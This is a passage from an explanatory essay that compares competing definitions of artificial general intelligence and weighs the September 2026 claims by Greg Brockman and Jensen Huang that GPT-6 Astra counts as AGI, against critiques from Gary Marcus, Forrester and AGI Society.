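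*Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the framework includes learning new skills among the tasks a general system must perform, which is the closest it comes to few-shot learning or meta-learning. The framework is based on what a system can do, not how the system does it, so it doesn't require causal reasoning as such. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the framework for treating systems as either narrow or general, and propose five degrees of generality instead.

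Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, would give up the term AGI. They argue that people are specialised in what helped their ancestors survive, rather than general. For example, Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, yet ordinary computers easily beat him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that, given enough time, memory and data, a brain can learn anything a computer can. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory. This dispute has little bearing on definitions under which a machine only has to match people, whether or not people are general.

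Goldfeder and colleagues propose an alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also learn useful things that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks, so learning is central. They also recommend world models, which involve knowledge of what actions do, for planning and for handling tasks without examples. But a system can adapt quickly without being sample-efficient. A computer that plays a million simulated games in an hour adapts quickly but needs far more experience than a person. Goldfeder and colleagues fault OpenAI's definition for being impossible to assess, but theirs could be just as hard to assess because somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

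The Tong Test would place an AI system in a virtual world with objects and other agents. Peng and colleagues want an AGI to handle an unlimited range of tasks there, set its own tasks, hold values in line with those of people, understand causes, and have a body. This is the only one of these definitions that makes causal understanding a separate criterion. Few-shot learning and meta-learning are implicit in the requirement that a system cope with unexpected situations. The requirement for good values belongs more naturally in a test of safety, since people with bad values can be very intelligent.

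OpenAI's charter gives the best-known economic definition of AGI, describing it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition mentions none of the three abilities, so they matter only as far as the work requires them, which it usually does when jobs change. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly also considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has generated large profits without being intelligent.

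### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 the start of the "AGI era", as The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports. He had already said in the spring that text models were "going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. In an interview about Astra, he said that people might look back on this period as the time when somebody created AGI, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

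Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was more definite, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September and crediting Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. It was his second such announcement that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

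The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive (Fortune, 2026). Huang does, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make his claim false. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem.

Marcus pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. The two would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence that a system is general. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus also co-authored Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. This is a fair criticism of the ten tasks as a minimum standard, but it doesn't help Huang, who had offered no standard.

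AGI Society more usefully compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game to Levels of AGI. It found evidence for several components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested Astra directly on others. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. A different, internal model generated the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, so the proof would be evidence about OpenAI's research, not about Astra, which Huang had called AGI.

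Brockman's claim can at least be compared with his own company's charter, which defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. The Remote Labor Index covers only freelance projects that people can do at a computer, which should suit an AI system better than physical work. Even so, Astra matched or beat the professional on only about a fifth of the projects, well short of the charter's standard.
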